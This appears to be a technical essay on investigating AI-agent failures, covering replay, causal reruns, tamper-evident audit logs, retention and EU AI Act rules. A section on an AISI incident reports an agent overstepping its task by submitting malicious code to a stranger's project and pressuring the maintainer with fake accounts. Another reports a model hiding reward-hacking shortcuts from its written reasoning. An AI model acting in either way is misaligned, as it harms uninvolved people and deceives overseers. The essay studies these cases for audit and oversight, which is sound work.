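Small differences add up over a long run. If each step repeats with probability $p$, independently of the others, a run of $n$ steps repeats exactly with probability $p^n$:

| Chance that a step repeats | 8 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 92% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The table shows why a single live rerun is a poor test. An agent that repeats 99 percent of its steps would fail to reproduce a 100-step run about two times in three, so a buyer who tried once would probably conclude that replay was broken. This calculation treats steps as independent, which real steps are not, since a run that has diverged once will probably diverge again.

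An investigator also doesn't need a rerun to match the original exactly. The two descriptions of Feynman's birthplace differ in wording, but both are correct. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) likewise distinguishes variation inside the model from variation in what the process does. If, in a rerun of the invoice task, the agent words the confirmation email differently but sends the money to the same stranger, the failure has recurred.

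So the buyer has to define "the same result" before starting. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which to compare two runs, including the final decision, the set of tools used, the order of the tools, and the tools with their arguments. In the invoice example, a run that pays the stranger and a run that pays the supplier can use the same tools in the same order and both end in "paid". They differ only in the account number, which is an argument. If the original run paid the stranger and the replay paid the supplier, a vendor that compared only tool names would still report a perfect replay.

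The score for a live rerun is then how often the outcome recurs, such as "the payment went to the stranger's account in 19 of 20 reruns". For 19 of 20, the Wilson interval puts the true rate between about 76 and 99 percent. Five reruns would give a much wider interval, so the scale requires at least 20.

The rate at which replays reproduce a failure does not by itself show whether the replay is good. Some failures are rare, and even a faithful replay will seldom reproduce them. To test the replay, the buyer needs a failure whose true rate is known. Suppose the buyer plants an error in a trial account and gives the agent the same task there 40 times, and it fails 30 times. The vendor then replays one of the failed runs 40 times from its saved starting point. If about 30 of the replays fail, the vendor has probably saved everything that matters. If only 12 fail, something is missing from the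 record, perhaps an entry in memory.

### Rerunning the payment with a different supplier record

In the invoice case, the investigator replays the run from the saved responses up to the memory lookup, changes the supplier record that comes back, and lets the model continue live. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes software that does this. The software returns the recorded responses up to a chosen point without contacting the model's provider or the tools, restores the files to their state at that point, and runs everything afterwards live. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies the idea to agents that search for information. It keeps the earlier steps fixed, deletes one of ten search results, and observes what the agent does without it.

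After the change, the saved responses may no longer match the agent's requests. The agent will try to pay a different account, and the bank never answered such a request. The investigator therefore needs a dummy bank that responds to any payment and enforces the same spending limit. The manager's approval is harder to replace. The saved approval was for a request that may have shown the stranger's account number, and nobody knows how the manager would have responded to a request with a different number. The investigator can write a script that approves everything, but this assumes the manager did not look at the number.

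Suppose that 20 runs of each version give these invented results:

| Supplier record | Pays the stranger | Pays the supplier | Stops and asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| As found | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct account number | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Removed | 0 | 6 | 14 |

Correcting the record lowers the rate of misdirected payments from 95 percent to 0, so the wrong number in the record was a cause of the loss. Removing the record also prevents the loss, but in six runs the agent then took the account number from the invoice, which company rules forbid. Those payments reached the right supplier only because the invoice was genuine.

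The runs with the record unchanged are as important as the others. *ReplayRCA* (2026) calls such runs a placebo. It first checks that the restored environment reproduces every earlier observation byte for byte. It then replaces one of the agent's actions and lets the agent continue. For the placebo, it restores the same point, repeats the original action and again lets the agent continue. The effect of the change is the difference between the two success rates.

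Without a placebo, an investigator can easily blame the wrong step. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns the failure into a success. Suppose that a failure recurs in 80 percent of unchanged reruns, and an investigator tries five replacements for a step that had nothing to do with it. The chance that at least one run succeeds by luck is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

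so on this rule alone, the investigator would blame a harmless step two times in three. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) identifies the underlying problem, which is that rerunning from one step also gives every later step a new chance to come out differently.

*Causal Agent Replay* also covers failures that have more than one sufficient cause, such as a wrong account number in both the supplier record and an old note. Correcting either one alone might change nothing, so an investigator who tested them separately would wrongly clear both. The paper uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages the effect of each correction over every possible order of making them. In this example, the first correction has no effect and the second prevents the loss. Each cause comes second in half of the orders, so each gets a score of 0.5. The number of combinations grows quickly as causes are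 added, so the paper estimates the value from a sample of runs.

The order of the runs also matters. If the investigator does all the unchanged runs on Monday and all the changed runs on Friday, an unannounced model update on Wednesday could produce the whole difference. Hagar's tool can randomize the order to avoid this. He used it to run 3,000 trials with six models, keeping the search results fixed and changing only the agent's stored memory about the user. A memory that the user liked a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. This effect would be hard to establish from logs alone, because in ordinary use the memory, the question and the search results all vary together.

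### The AI Security Institute's investigation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has investigated a real incident using reruns with changes. In July 2026 it was testing whether AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. According to its *Incident Report*, in ten of the 122 runs, which used several models, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The model had described the people involved as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise.

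Ten of 122 is about 8 percent. If a single model misbehaved at that rate, an investigator who reran the challenge from the start would need about 35 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) started much later in the run, just before the model submitted the code.

At that point the team had the harness compact the history into a summary, as it had done during the original test. They then edited the summary to add facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access produced all the tool responses, so the model could not harm anyone. The team ran 25 samples with no edits and 25 with each even number of edits up to 16, or 225 runs per model.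 Across the ten models tested, the model continued the attack or prepared to in 42 percent of runs.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 edits, despite having more information (Wilson interval 87 to 100 percent). After the team added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued the attack in three of 25 runs (4 to 30 percent). The intervals do not overlap, so the instruction clearly made a difference.

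In separate runs, the team stopped the model at the same point and asked it about the attack. After an average of about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. The model could therefore give the right answer when asked and still attack when it resumed the task. Without the reruns, an investigator reading the original log might reasonably have concluded that the model lacked the facts.

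The reruns were not exact copies of the incident. The original summary contained misleading words such as "persona" and "sim", and the team replaced them with neutral ones in every run, including those with no added facts. This made the baseline more accurate, but without a run that used the unchanged summary, the experiment cannot show how much those words contributed to the original attack.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main results on the incident for this reason. Opus 5.5 never attacked, but they think this may be partly because it suspected it was being tested. A buyer who replays an invoice against a dummy bank has the same problem, and should check whether the agent's written reasoning mentions a test.

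### Reproducing a failure without explaining it

Järviniemi and colleagues interpret their results as "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task, and they suspect that training encouraged it. They call the evidence about training fairly indirect because they did not know how the model was trained. Their reruns reliably reproduced the attack and ruled out one explanation, but did not establish which explanation is correct.

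A recorded rerun explains even less. It will reproduce the misdirected payment every time, because the model's order to pay is in the record. This helps a developer find a fault in the harness, since they can correct the code and run it again on the same responses. But it can't show why the model did not detect the wrong account number. Even the changed rerun of the invoice run shows only that the supplier record affected the outcome. To confirm that the forged email was the cause, the investigator would have to repeat the earlier run without the email.

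Replay can also cause new harm, because a live rerun that still has access to the real bank may pay the stranger a second time. *AgentReplay* (2026) avoids this by following the recorded steps and reproducing only how long each tool took. That is enough for its purpose of measuring the speed of model servers, but a changed rerun needs tools that respond to new requests. The buyer should give the replay separate credentials that work only on dummy systems, and check the logs of both the dummy bank and the real bank after the first run.

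The strongest objection to scoring replay is that the vendor doesn't control all of it. A vendor can save every item in the table and still lose the ability to do live reruns on the day its provider retires the model. AISI had help that most buyers will not get, including the models' full written reasoning and versions with the cybersecurity filters turned off. An investigator who can't rerun the model has the same problem whoever is responsible, but it seems unfair to mark a vendor down for its provider's decisions. The best solution is to report the levels separately. Viewing and recorded reruns depend on the vendor and should keep working for as long as the record and the harness code exist. Live and changed reruns also depend on the provider, so their scores need to include the test date and the model version the provider returned. A vendor that runs an open-weight model on its own servers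 can keep the old version and offer all four levels, though it may have to use a less capable model.

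## Judging whether the record can be believed

The tests of completeness, tracing and replay all rely on the log being accurate. Suppose that after the supplier complains, someone at the vendor opens the log and replaces the stranger's account number in the memory lookup with the supplier's real one. An investigator would then conclude that the memory was correct and the model mistyped the number, and so blame the wrong component. A replay would start from a state that never existed. The buyer needs to know whether anyone could make such a change unnoticed, and whether the entries were true when the software wrote them.

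### Four levels of protection

Nian and colleagues grade integrity from 0 to 3:

| Level | How it works | What an intact log proves |
|---|---|---|
| 0. None | The log is an ordinary file or database table | Nothing, since anyone with access could have edited it |
| 1. Append-only | The storage accepts new entries but refuses to delete or reorder old ones | No entry has gone missing since it was stored, if whoever runs the storage enforced the rule |
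| 2. Hash-chained | Each entry includes a code computed from the entry before it | Nobody has changed an entry without also recomputing every later code |
| 3. Signed | The writer adds a digital signature to each entry or batch | The holder of a particular key signed this exact text, and it has not changed since |

Few agents get past level 1. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the source code of 16 agent frameworks and quote the lines behind each verdict. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check, and the other three kept just an append-only log written by the framework itself. A model from a second vendor reached the same verdict on 15 of the 16.

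### Three entries in a chain

In a hash chain, each entry's hash, or short code, depends on the previous hash and the entry's own content. A toy version multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. The first entry uses 00 as its previous hash.

| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The supplier record gives account 4471 | 3 × 00 + 4471 = 4471 | 71 |
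| 2. The manager approves 12,480 euros | 3 × 71 + 12,480 = 12,693 | 93 |
| 3. The agent pays into account 4471 | 3 × 93 + 4471 = 4750 | 50 |

Now someone changes the account number in entry 1 to 8306, the supplier's real account. A verifier, a program that repeats the calculations, gets the hash 06 for that entry, but the log has 71. The forger can replace 71 with 06, but then entry 2 should have the hash 98, and the log has 93. If the forger corrects that too, entry 3 should have 65 instead of 50.

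A forger who corrects all three hashes makes the chain consistent again. The only sign of the change is the final hash, which is now 65, and only someone who kept a copy of the old hash can notice. Such a copy, usually stored with the number of entries, is called a checkpoint. It can expose tampering by the vendor only if someone outside the vendor's control holds it.

The toy hash is too weak for real use because account 8371 would give the same code as 4471. Real systems mostly use SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible results. Nobody has published a practical way to find two texts that give the same result. The technique is older than AI agents, and *NovaFabric* traces it to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

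### What a signature does not prove

Software signs an entry by combining it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce one. A forger without the key therefore can't rebuild the chain, but the vendor normally holds the key and can sign a rewritten log as easily as the original.

Signatures don't reveal every deletion. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a short test of a signed and chained log in which the verifier caught changed entries and forged signatures but didn't detect when entries were missing from the end, because nothing recorded how long the log should be.

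Protecting an entry against later changes does not make it true either. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a coding harness's log, then made the harness write false entries. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had altered the logs after the harness wrote them.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that this limit applies to any log that the audited party writes alone. Applied to the invoice agent, the proof compares two possible histories that leave identical logs, hashes and signatures. In one, a manager approved every payment. In the other, the agent also made an unapproved payment that the harness never logged. A method that reads only the log must give the same answer in both cases, so it can never safely conclude that a manager approved every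 payment, only that the log doesn't settle the question.

A level on the scale is therefore not enough to describe a product. A hash-chained log protects better against the vendor when the customer holds a checkpoint than a signed log does when the vendor holds the only key, even though the signed log has the higher level. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* says that a toolkit keeps append-only, hash-chained logs of every tool call. That claim corresponds to level 2, but a buyer would still need to ask who outside the operator holds a checkpoint.

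### Three working systems

AEGIS, the tool-call checkpoint, reaches level 3 because it chains and signs its entries. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) timed 1,000 consecutive tool calls on a local installation and found a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. That delay covers the whole checkpoint, including extracting the text from a call, a network request, a scan for risks and a check against the rules, so the audit log probably accounts for a small part of it. One call in 100 took more than 23.1 milliseconds. A chart in the same paper shows slightly different values, including a median of 8.1 milliseconds.

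*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) goes further by sending checkpoints outside the company. The recorder groups events into batches of 100 and combines their hashes in pairs until one remains. It posts that last hash to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Someone can then prove that a particular event belongs to a batch by showing about seven hashes, without revealing the other 99 events.

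Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by tampering with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions:

| Tampering | Hash chain only | Chain and batches | With outside checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% caught | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping two events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a second, rewritten history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

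The chain alone missed edits and deletions only at the last event, which has no successor to expose the change.

Outside checkpoints protect only the entries made before them. With one event per second and a checkpoint every 100 events, an attacker who took over the computer could rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of the record. From then on, the attacker could also write false entries, and later checkpoints would preserve them.

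Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds with every protection on, versus 20 for a plain log, and storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes. The paper estimates that checkpoints for 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on the Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a network built on top of it.

Halo-record is a small open-source package that a vendor adds to its agent. Its author, Brian Kuan, designed it so that a customer can verify the log without a key, an account or the vendor's permission. The package's documentation describes a hash chain like the toy example, with 64 zeros in place of 00. It mentions no signing key, which puts the package at level 2.

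Zorz (2026) explains in *Halo-record* that a vendor could still delete an embarrassing day's entries and rebuild the chain. To prevent this, an outside "witness" periodically stores the number of entries and the latest hash. A vendor can run its own witness, but that proves nothing to a customer. The argument for an outside witness is correct, though Kuan has a financial interest in it because he plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness. He told Zorz that adopters so far are mostly engineers and security researchers trying the project out.

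Halo-record also logs a hash and a redacted summary of tool inputs instead of the raw inputs. This protects secrets, but it could make the invoice case harder to investigate. If the summary left out the account number, the investigator would have to get the payment order from another source and check that its hash matched the one in the log.

The costs of these systems are hard to compare because their developers timed different things. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a system for controlling agents' tools, gives a figure for the hash chain alone:

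| System | What the time covers | Time per call or event |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | The whole checkpoint, including a network request | 8.3 ms |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | All identity, permission and logging checks for one tool call | 0.174 ms |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Recording one event with every protection on | 0.048 ms |
| *Governed MCP* | Adding one entry to a hash chain | 0.0007 ms |

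The people who built the system produced every figure, and none comes from a customer's installation. Even so, the figures would have to be wrong by a factor of 100 or more for the delay to matter beside a model call that takes seconds. A more serious limitation is that the Agent Flight Recorder, like AEGIS, can't record actions that bypass it, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly say that completeness is not a goal.

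### Why the agent should not write its own record

Shah and Kathrotia want harness code to write each log entry at the moment information moves, in a store the agent cannot modify. They reject the easier method of storing the model's own summary of what it did, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

The harness also has to avoid copying claims about origin from the text it handles. The forged email might include the line "Source: verified supplier portal", and a poorly designed harness could log that as the source. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which one such planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Linking each result to the tool call that produced it solved the problem.

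The reasoning that many models write before they act can be unreliable evidence, even though it looks better than a summary written afterwards, because training can change what a model writes without changing its behaviour to match. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

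This was one training run, described by the company that made the model, so the percentages may not apply to other models. But in general, an investigator can't assume that nothing happened because the reasoning doesn't mention it. A buyer usually can't tell whether a similar penalty affected the model in its own product. AISI's reruns of the Mythos 5 incident showed a related mismatch between the model's answers and its actions.

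Ezell and colleagues recommend logging an agent's reasoning, but not every developer does. The Agent Flight Recorder records the proposed action instead, partly because reasoning varies between model versions and partly because providers may forbid customers to store it. Where the provider allows it, keeping the reasoning seems better, because an investigator can use it to decide what to check next. But it should be labeled as the model's statement, and it should never be used to fill a required field such as the approver's name.

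The label matters because readers are bad at telling an agent's statements from evidence for them. Dai and colleagues asked three AI models to investigate logs, quote the passages they relied on, and mark which passages had support beyond the agent's own words. All three overestimated the share with such support, by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points.

A log written by the harness is a single source, and it can be incomplete even when nothing in it is false. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejected some of the model's replies and logged neither the replies nor the rejections. This affected 19 of 28 runs with one model.

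The researchers propose using a separate program to record the traffic between harness and model, the processes that start and the files that change. They compared its record with harness logs, some of which they had deliberately altered, using rules fixed before the runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In a harder test, the harness reported a failed software test to the model as passed and logged the same false result. The traffic record then contained the false result too, but the process record showed the failure in all 11 runs where it occurred. The tasks lasted seven minutes at most, and the researchers were testing their own tool.

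For the invoice agent, the bank already keeps its own record of payments. The approval also needs a record that the agent doesn't write. Zhao distinguishes a confirmation that the agent's own chat window logs from a permission that a separate server issues and records. The company should have its approval system record the manager's decision, along with the amount and account number approved. If the approval appears only in the agent's log, the manager can deny giving it and nobody can settle the dispute.

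### Altering a copy of the log

A buyer can test integrity in an afternoon. Export the log of a trial run, keep the original, and run the vendor's verifier on an untouched copy. It should pass, because a verifier that rejects every log would otherwise get a perfect score. Then make one alteration to each of several fresh copies and run the verifier again. The expected results depend on the protection:

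| Alteration | Hash chain | Chain and signatures | Chain and outside checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the account number in a middle entry | Noticed | Noticed | Noticed |
| Delete a middle entry | Noticed | Noticed | Noticed |
| Delete the last entry | Missed | Missed | Noticed |
| Change an entry and recompute all later hashes | Missed | Noticed, unless the forger has the key | Noticed |

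The last column assumes that the checkpoint is newer than the altered entries and that the verifier consults it. The buyer should also get the public key or checkpoint separately from the log, since a forger who can replace it along with the log could make any log pass verification.

For each alteration, the buyer records whether the verifier detected it, which entry the verifier identified and how long the check took. The verifier in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, reports the first break in the chain and whether the cause is a missing entry, a wrong link or changed content, which is much more useful than only reporting "invalid". The buyer should measure the time taken, which Nian and colleagues call verification cost, on a log of realistic size. If checking an entry took as long as the Flight Recorder takes to write one, checking a million entries would take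 about 48 seconds.

To test for tampering by the vendor as well, the buyer can ask the vendor's engineers to change one entry in a trial log and use their own keys and tools to make the altered log pass verification. If they succeed, the log is protected only against outsiders. The buyer might record the overall result as "level 3, no outside checkpoint, three of four alterations noticed, vendor able to rewrite, 2 seconds for 10,000 entries".

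If an append-only log has no hashes, the buyer can't verify it from a copy and has to try deleting a stored entry from an administrator's account instead. If the vendor controls the storage, even a failed deletion proves little. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* points out that an append-only log in the operator's own systems still requires trust in the operator.

Reading the log carefully cannot replace a verifier. Dai and colleagues made one careful change to each of 115 logs. The AI model that was best at telling altered logs from clean ones flagged 49 percent of the altered logs and 5 percent of the clean ones. Panels of three people flagged 37 percent of the altered logs and 10 percent of the clean ones.

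### Whether a trusted operator needs cryptography

Most agent failures are honest mistakes, and most companies don't suspect their own staff of forging logs, so hashes and signatures are arguably a distraction. Signing a log that leaves out the approver's name only preserves the gap. The evidence partly supports this view. The misleading logs that Dai and colleagues found in normal use came almost entirely from SWE-agent's faulty logging, and a hash chain would have verified every one of them as unaltered. In tests of hashes and signatures, all the tampering was deliberate, so the results don't show how often tampering happens in real companies. A buyer who can afford only one improvement should usually choose a more complete log.

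However, the company may stop trusting its vendor after the payment goes astray. The two may disagree about who should bear the loss, and the vendor holds the main evidence. A checkpoint taken after the complaint can't show what the log contained earlier. Other people and programs may also have had access to the log, including an intruder or the agent itself. Hash chains also reveal some accidents, such as a batch of entries lost when a company moves its data to new storage.

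Stronger protection is easier to overdo. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who built a blockchain system, say a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits. They recommend a public blockchain only where the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on someone neutral to hold the checkpoints. A company and its vendor already have a contract, so they can name a time-stamping service in it. The vendor could also email the customer the number of entries and the latest hash every evening. This costs almost nothing and would expose any later change to that day's log.

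## How long records are kept and who may read them

Even a tamper-evident log can't help investigators explain a failure if the log is deleted before anyone discovers the problem. Vendors usually state retention as a number of days. To judge whether that is long enough, a buyer needs an estimate of how long it takes to discover failures.

### Matching the period to the delay

Suppose that a company discovers its agent's failures after 60 days on average, and that the delays follow an exponential distribution. This means an undiscovered failure is equally likely to surface on any given day, however old it is. If a log lasts $T$ days and the mean delay is $m$, the share of failures that surface while the log still exists is

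$$1 - e^{-T/m}$$

A 30-day log still exists for 39 percent of failures, and a 180-day log for 95 percent.

The misdirected payment requires a longer period because its cause lies in an earlier run. If the agent wrote the wrong account number into the supplier record 42 days before the payment, the log of that run was already 42 days old when the money left. The log also has to last until the investigator obtains a copy. With $g$ for the gap between cause and failure and $a$ for the time it takes to get access, the share becomes

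$$R = 1 - e^{-(T-g-a)/m} \quad \text{if } T > g + a, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

With immediate access, the results are:

| Log lasts | Log of the payment still exists | Log of the memory edit still exists |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 39% | 0% |
| 90 days | 78% | 55% |
| 180 days | 95% | 90% |
| 365 days | 99.8% | 99.5% |

Slow access has the same effect as a shorter retention period. If the vendor takes ten days to supply a 30-day log, the share for the payment falls from 39 to 28 percent.

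An agent may use a memory entry for years, with no fixed upper limit. A sensible rule is to keep the log of a memory edit for as long as the entry is in use, and then for the normal retention period.

Real delays may not be exponential. If suppliers wait a month before chasing a missing payment, a 30-day log will cover almost none of these failures. A company with a list of past incidents can skip the formula and count how many surfaced within each period. But the list leaves out failures nobody has found yet, which tend to have long delays, so the count will overstate the share of failures that a short period covers.

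A company can also find failures sooner instead of keeping logs longer. Nian and colleagues define audit detection latency as the time from a violation to its discovery. If monthly checks with suppliers cut the mean delay from 60 to 30 days, a 90-day log of the payment would cover 95 percent of failures, the same share that a 180-day log covered before. Automatic rule checks would not have helped in the invoice case, because the payment broke none of the company's written rules.

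### What model providers keep by default

An agent's harness usually calls its model through an API, an interface for programs. As of November 2026, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days by default, and these may include prompts and responses. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same limit for API inputs and outputs. Both companies can keep data longer to meet legal requirements or enforce their usage policies.

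Some customers can get zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not store prompts and responses after answering a request. It doesn't cover every feature, as OpenAI's documentation and Anthropic's *API and data retention* show:

| Service | Default period | Zero retention available? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Responses, for calling a model | 30 days | Yes |
| OpenAI agents and conversations | Until deleted | No |
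| Anthropic Messages, for calling a model | Up to 30 days | Yes |
| Anthropic Managed Agents, session transcripts | Until deleted | No |
| Anthropic code execution, container data | Up to 30 days | No |

OpenAI's overview table lists the stored state for Responses as "None, see below for exceptions", but one exception is the default setting, which stores responses for at least 30 days.

A retention period of "until deleted" also sets no minimum. The transcript could last for years, or the account holder could delete it the day after a complaint. A buyer should therefore record who can delete a log as well as how long it is kept.

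Zero retention has exceptions even for the features it covers. Anthropic requires limited retention for some models, which it calls Covered Models. *Zero Data Retention for Claude and Anthropic*, a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, gives the period as 30 days, effective 9 June 2026, and identifies the models as Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic may also keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if it flags a session for a policy violation. Anthropic keeps these copies for its own safety work, so a buyer shouldn't count on them as evidence unless the contract gives the buyer access.

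Records kept for a long time may contain little content. Anthropic keeps the Activity Feed in its compliance tools for six years, but customers set how long chats and files are kept. The feed could therefore outlast the conversations by years. OpenAI keeps the logs on its enterprise compliance platform for 30 days and advises customers who want them for longer to download them continuously.

### One trace, several holders

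No single organisation necessarily holds the whole trace of the misdirected payment:

| Holder | Part of the trace | How the part can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts and responses, including the supplier record as the model received it | Deletion after 30 days, or no storage at all |
| Agent vendor | Tool calls, memory edits and the blocked payment | The vendor's own deletion schedule |
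| Customer | The forged email, the purchase order and the manager's approval | Routine clearing of mailboxes |
| Bank | The payment order and the account that received the money | The bank's own schedule |

The company in the invoice case may have no right to the provider's part of the records. In a model provider's documentation, "the customer" means whoever holds the API account, which here is the agent vendor. The company would have to ask the vendor, and the vendor would have to ask the provider, before the 30 days ran out.

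Which company's retention policy applies also depends on how the vendor buys the model. Anthropic is the data processor for its own API, but when the model is rented through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon is the processor and its policy applies. External tools can also keep data, and OpenAI warns that anything an agent sends to an outside MCP server falls under that server's retention policy.

The vendor's own log matters more when the model provider retains no data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says customers can investigate safety alerts using information in their own systems. If the vendor stored nothing there, nobody has the prompts. Full logging is still possible because the harness has every prompt before sending it. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) recommends saving a copy at that point, in storage that the agent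 can add to but not read, change or delete. If space is short, Darinor would prioritize search results and memory entries, since they differ between runs and are hard to reconstruct.

With this arrangement, the vendor or its customer decides how long to keep the prompts, and there are fewer copies to steal. But the provider no longer has an independent copy to compare with the vendor's log.

### What the law requires

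The EU's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The Act's record-keeping rule, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. For other systems, the article doesn't explicitly require logs to name the person who approved an action.

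Events are recorded throughout a system's lifetime, but the records need not be kept that long. Article 19 requires the company that puts the system on the market to keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system. Both duties apply unless other laws, especially data protection law, provide otherwise. If each company keeps only the logs under its own control, a customer may have no logs to keep when its vendor holds them all.

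These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act's timetable without changing the three articles:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

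An agent that pays suppliers probably isn't high-risk, so the company in the invoice case could not rely on the six-month minimum. The minimum is still a useful benchmark, because with a mean delay of 60 days, keeping logs for six months would preserve the record of the memory edit in about 90 percent of cases. By contrast, the EU's AI Office has five years to act on infringements involving the systems it supervises, mainly those built by the developer of the underlying model. It can order a company to retain data, but that doesn't help if the log has already been deleted.

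The amended Act also addresses cases where several parties hold the records. The maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including model providers, must specify in a written agreement what information and technical access the maker needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

Technical standards could settle what a log should contain, and the law firm Cooley says their late arrival is the main reason for the new dates. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* describes an international standard that sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. It was still a final draft in early December 2026. Adam Leon Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, says that a European companion, prEN 18229-1, had reached the consultation stage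 by June. European standards of this kind can give a product a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the legal requirement unless shown otherwise. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of the logging standard. Until then, a vendor that claims to follow ISO/IEC 24970 should say which draft it is following.

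Some sectors, such as finance, have their own rules. Under the AI Act, banks and other financial institutions must keep the logs of high-risk systems as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. In the United States, SEC Rule 17a-4 requires securities brokers to keep many business records for three or six years, with the first two years in an easily accessible place. Whether the rule covers an agent's log depends on what the log contains, but its separate requirement for easy access is a good model for buyers.

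Deadlines for reporting incidents also make quick access to records important. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from January 2027, so a developer it covers could not wait five days for another company to export a log. A misdirected payment would not count as such an incident, and neither law places a duty on a company that only buys an agent.

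### The case against keeping more

A complete log of the invoice agent contains much of the accounts department's mail, including bank details, names and disputes. European data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. People can also ask an organisation to erase their data, with exceptions such as when it needs the data for a legal claim. The AI Act leaves these rules in force, so the possibility of needing prompts later is a weak justification for keeping all of them indefinitely.

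Longer retention also makes a breach worse. If an agent produces about the same amount of data every day, a thief who copies a 180-day log gets six times as much as from a 30-day log. The added benefit shrinks as retention gets longer. In the earlier example, keeping the log of the payment for 365 days instead of 180 doubles the exposed data but covers only five percent more failures.

Stored conversations can also be sold. If an agent vendor goes bankrupt, for example, a buyer may want its customers' logs and may use them in ways the customers never agreed to. A vendor that keeps logs for longer has more of them to sell.

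These objections apply more strongly to keeping everything than to keeping a narrow record of payments, approvals and memory edits. The company already has to keep accounts of its payments, and the additional record of how each payment came about can omit most of the surrounding correspondence. But nobody knows in advance which emails will matter, and the forged one looked routine when it arrived.

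### Partial remedies and their costs

One remedy is to keep only hashes in the permanent log and store the full text separately. The company can then delete an email on request without breaking the hash chain. As with Halo-record, an investigator can check a copy from another source against the hash. But if no copy survives, the investigator can't recover the email from its hash, and a copy that differs by one character will not match. Hashes of short items also protect privacy poorly, because a computer can try every eight-digit account number within minutes. The harness should therefore add a random value to each item before hashing it, store that value with the text, and delete both together.

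Redaction removes sensitive details but leaves the rest of the entry readable. If the harness replaces every account number with "[removed]", the investigator can't see that the agent paid the wrong account. A better method is to replace each number with a code that stays the same throughout the log. The investigator can then see that the account paid has a different code from the account on the invoice, without seeing either number. To identify the stranger's account, the investigator needs the list that links codes to numbers, which the company has to protect.

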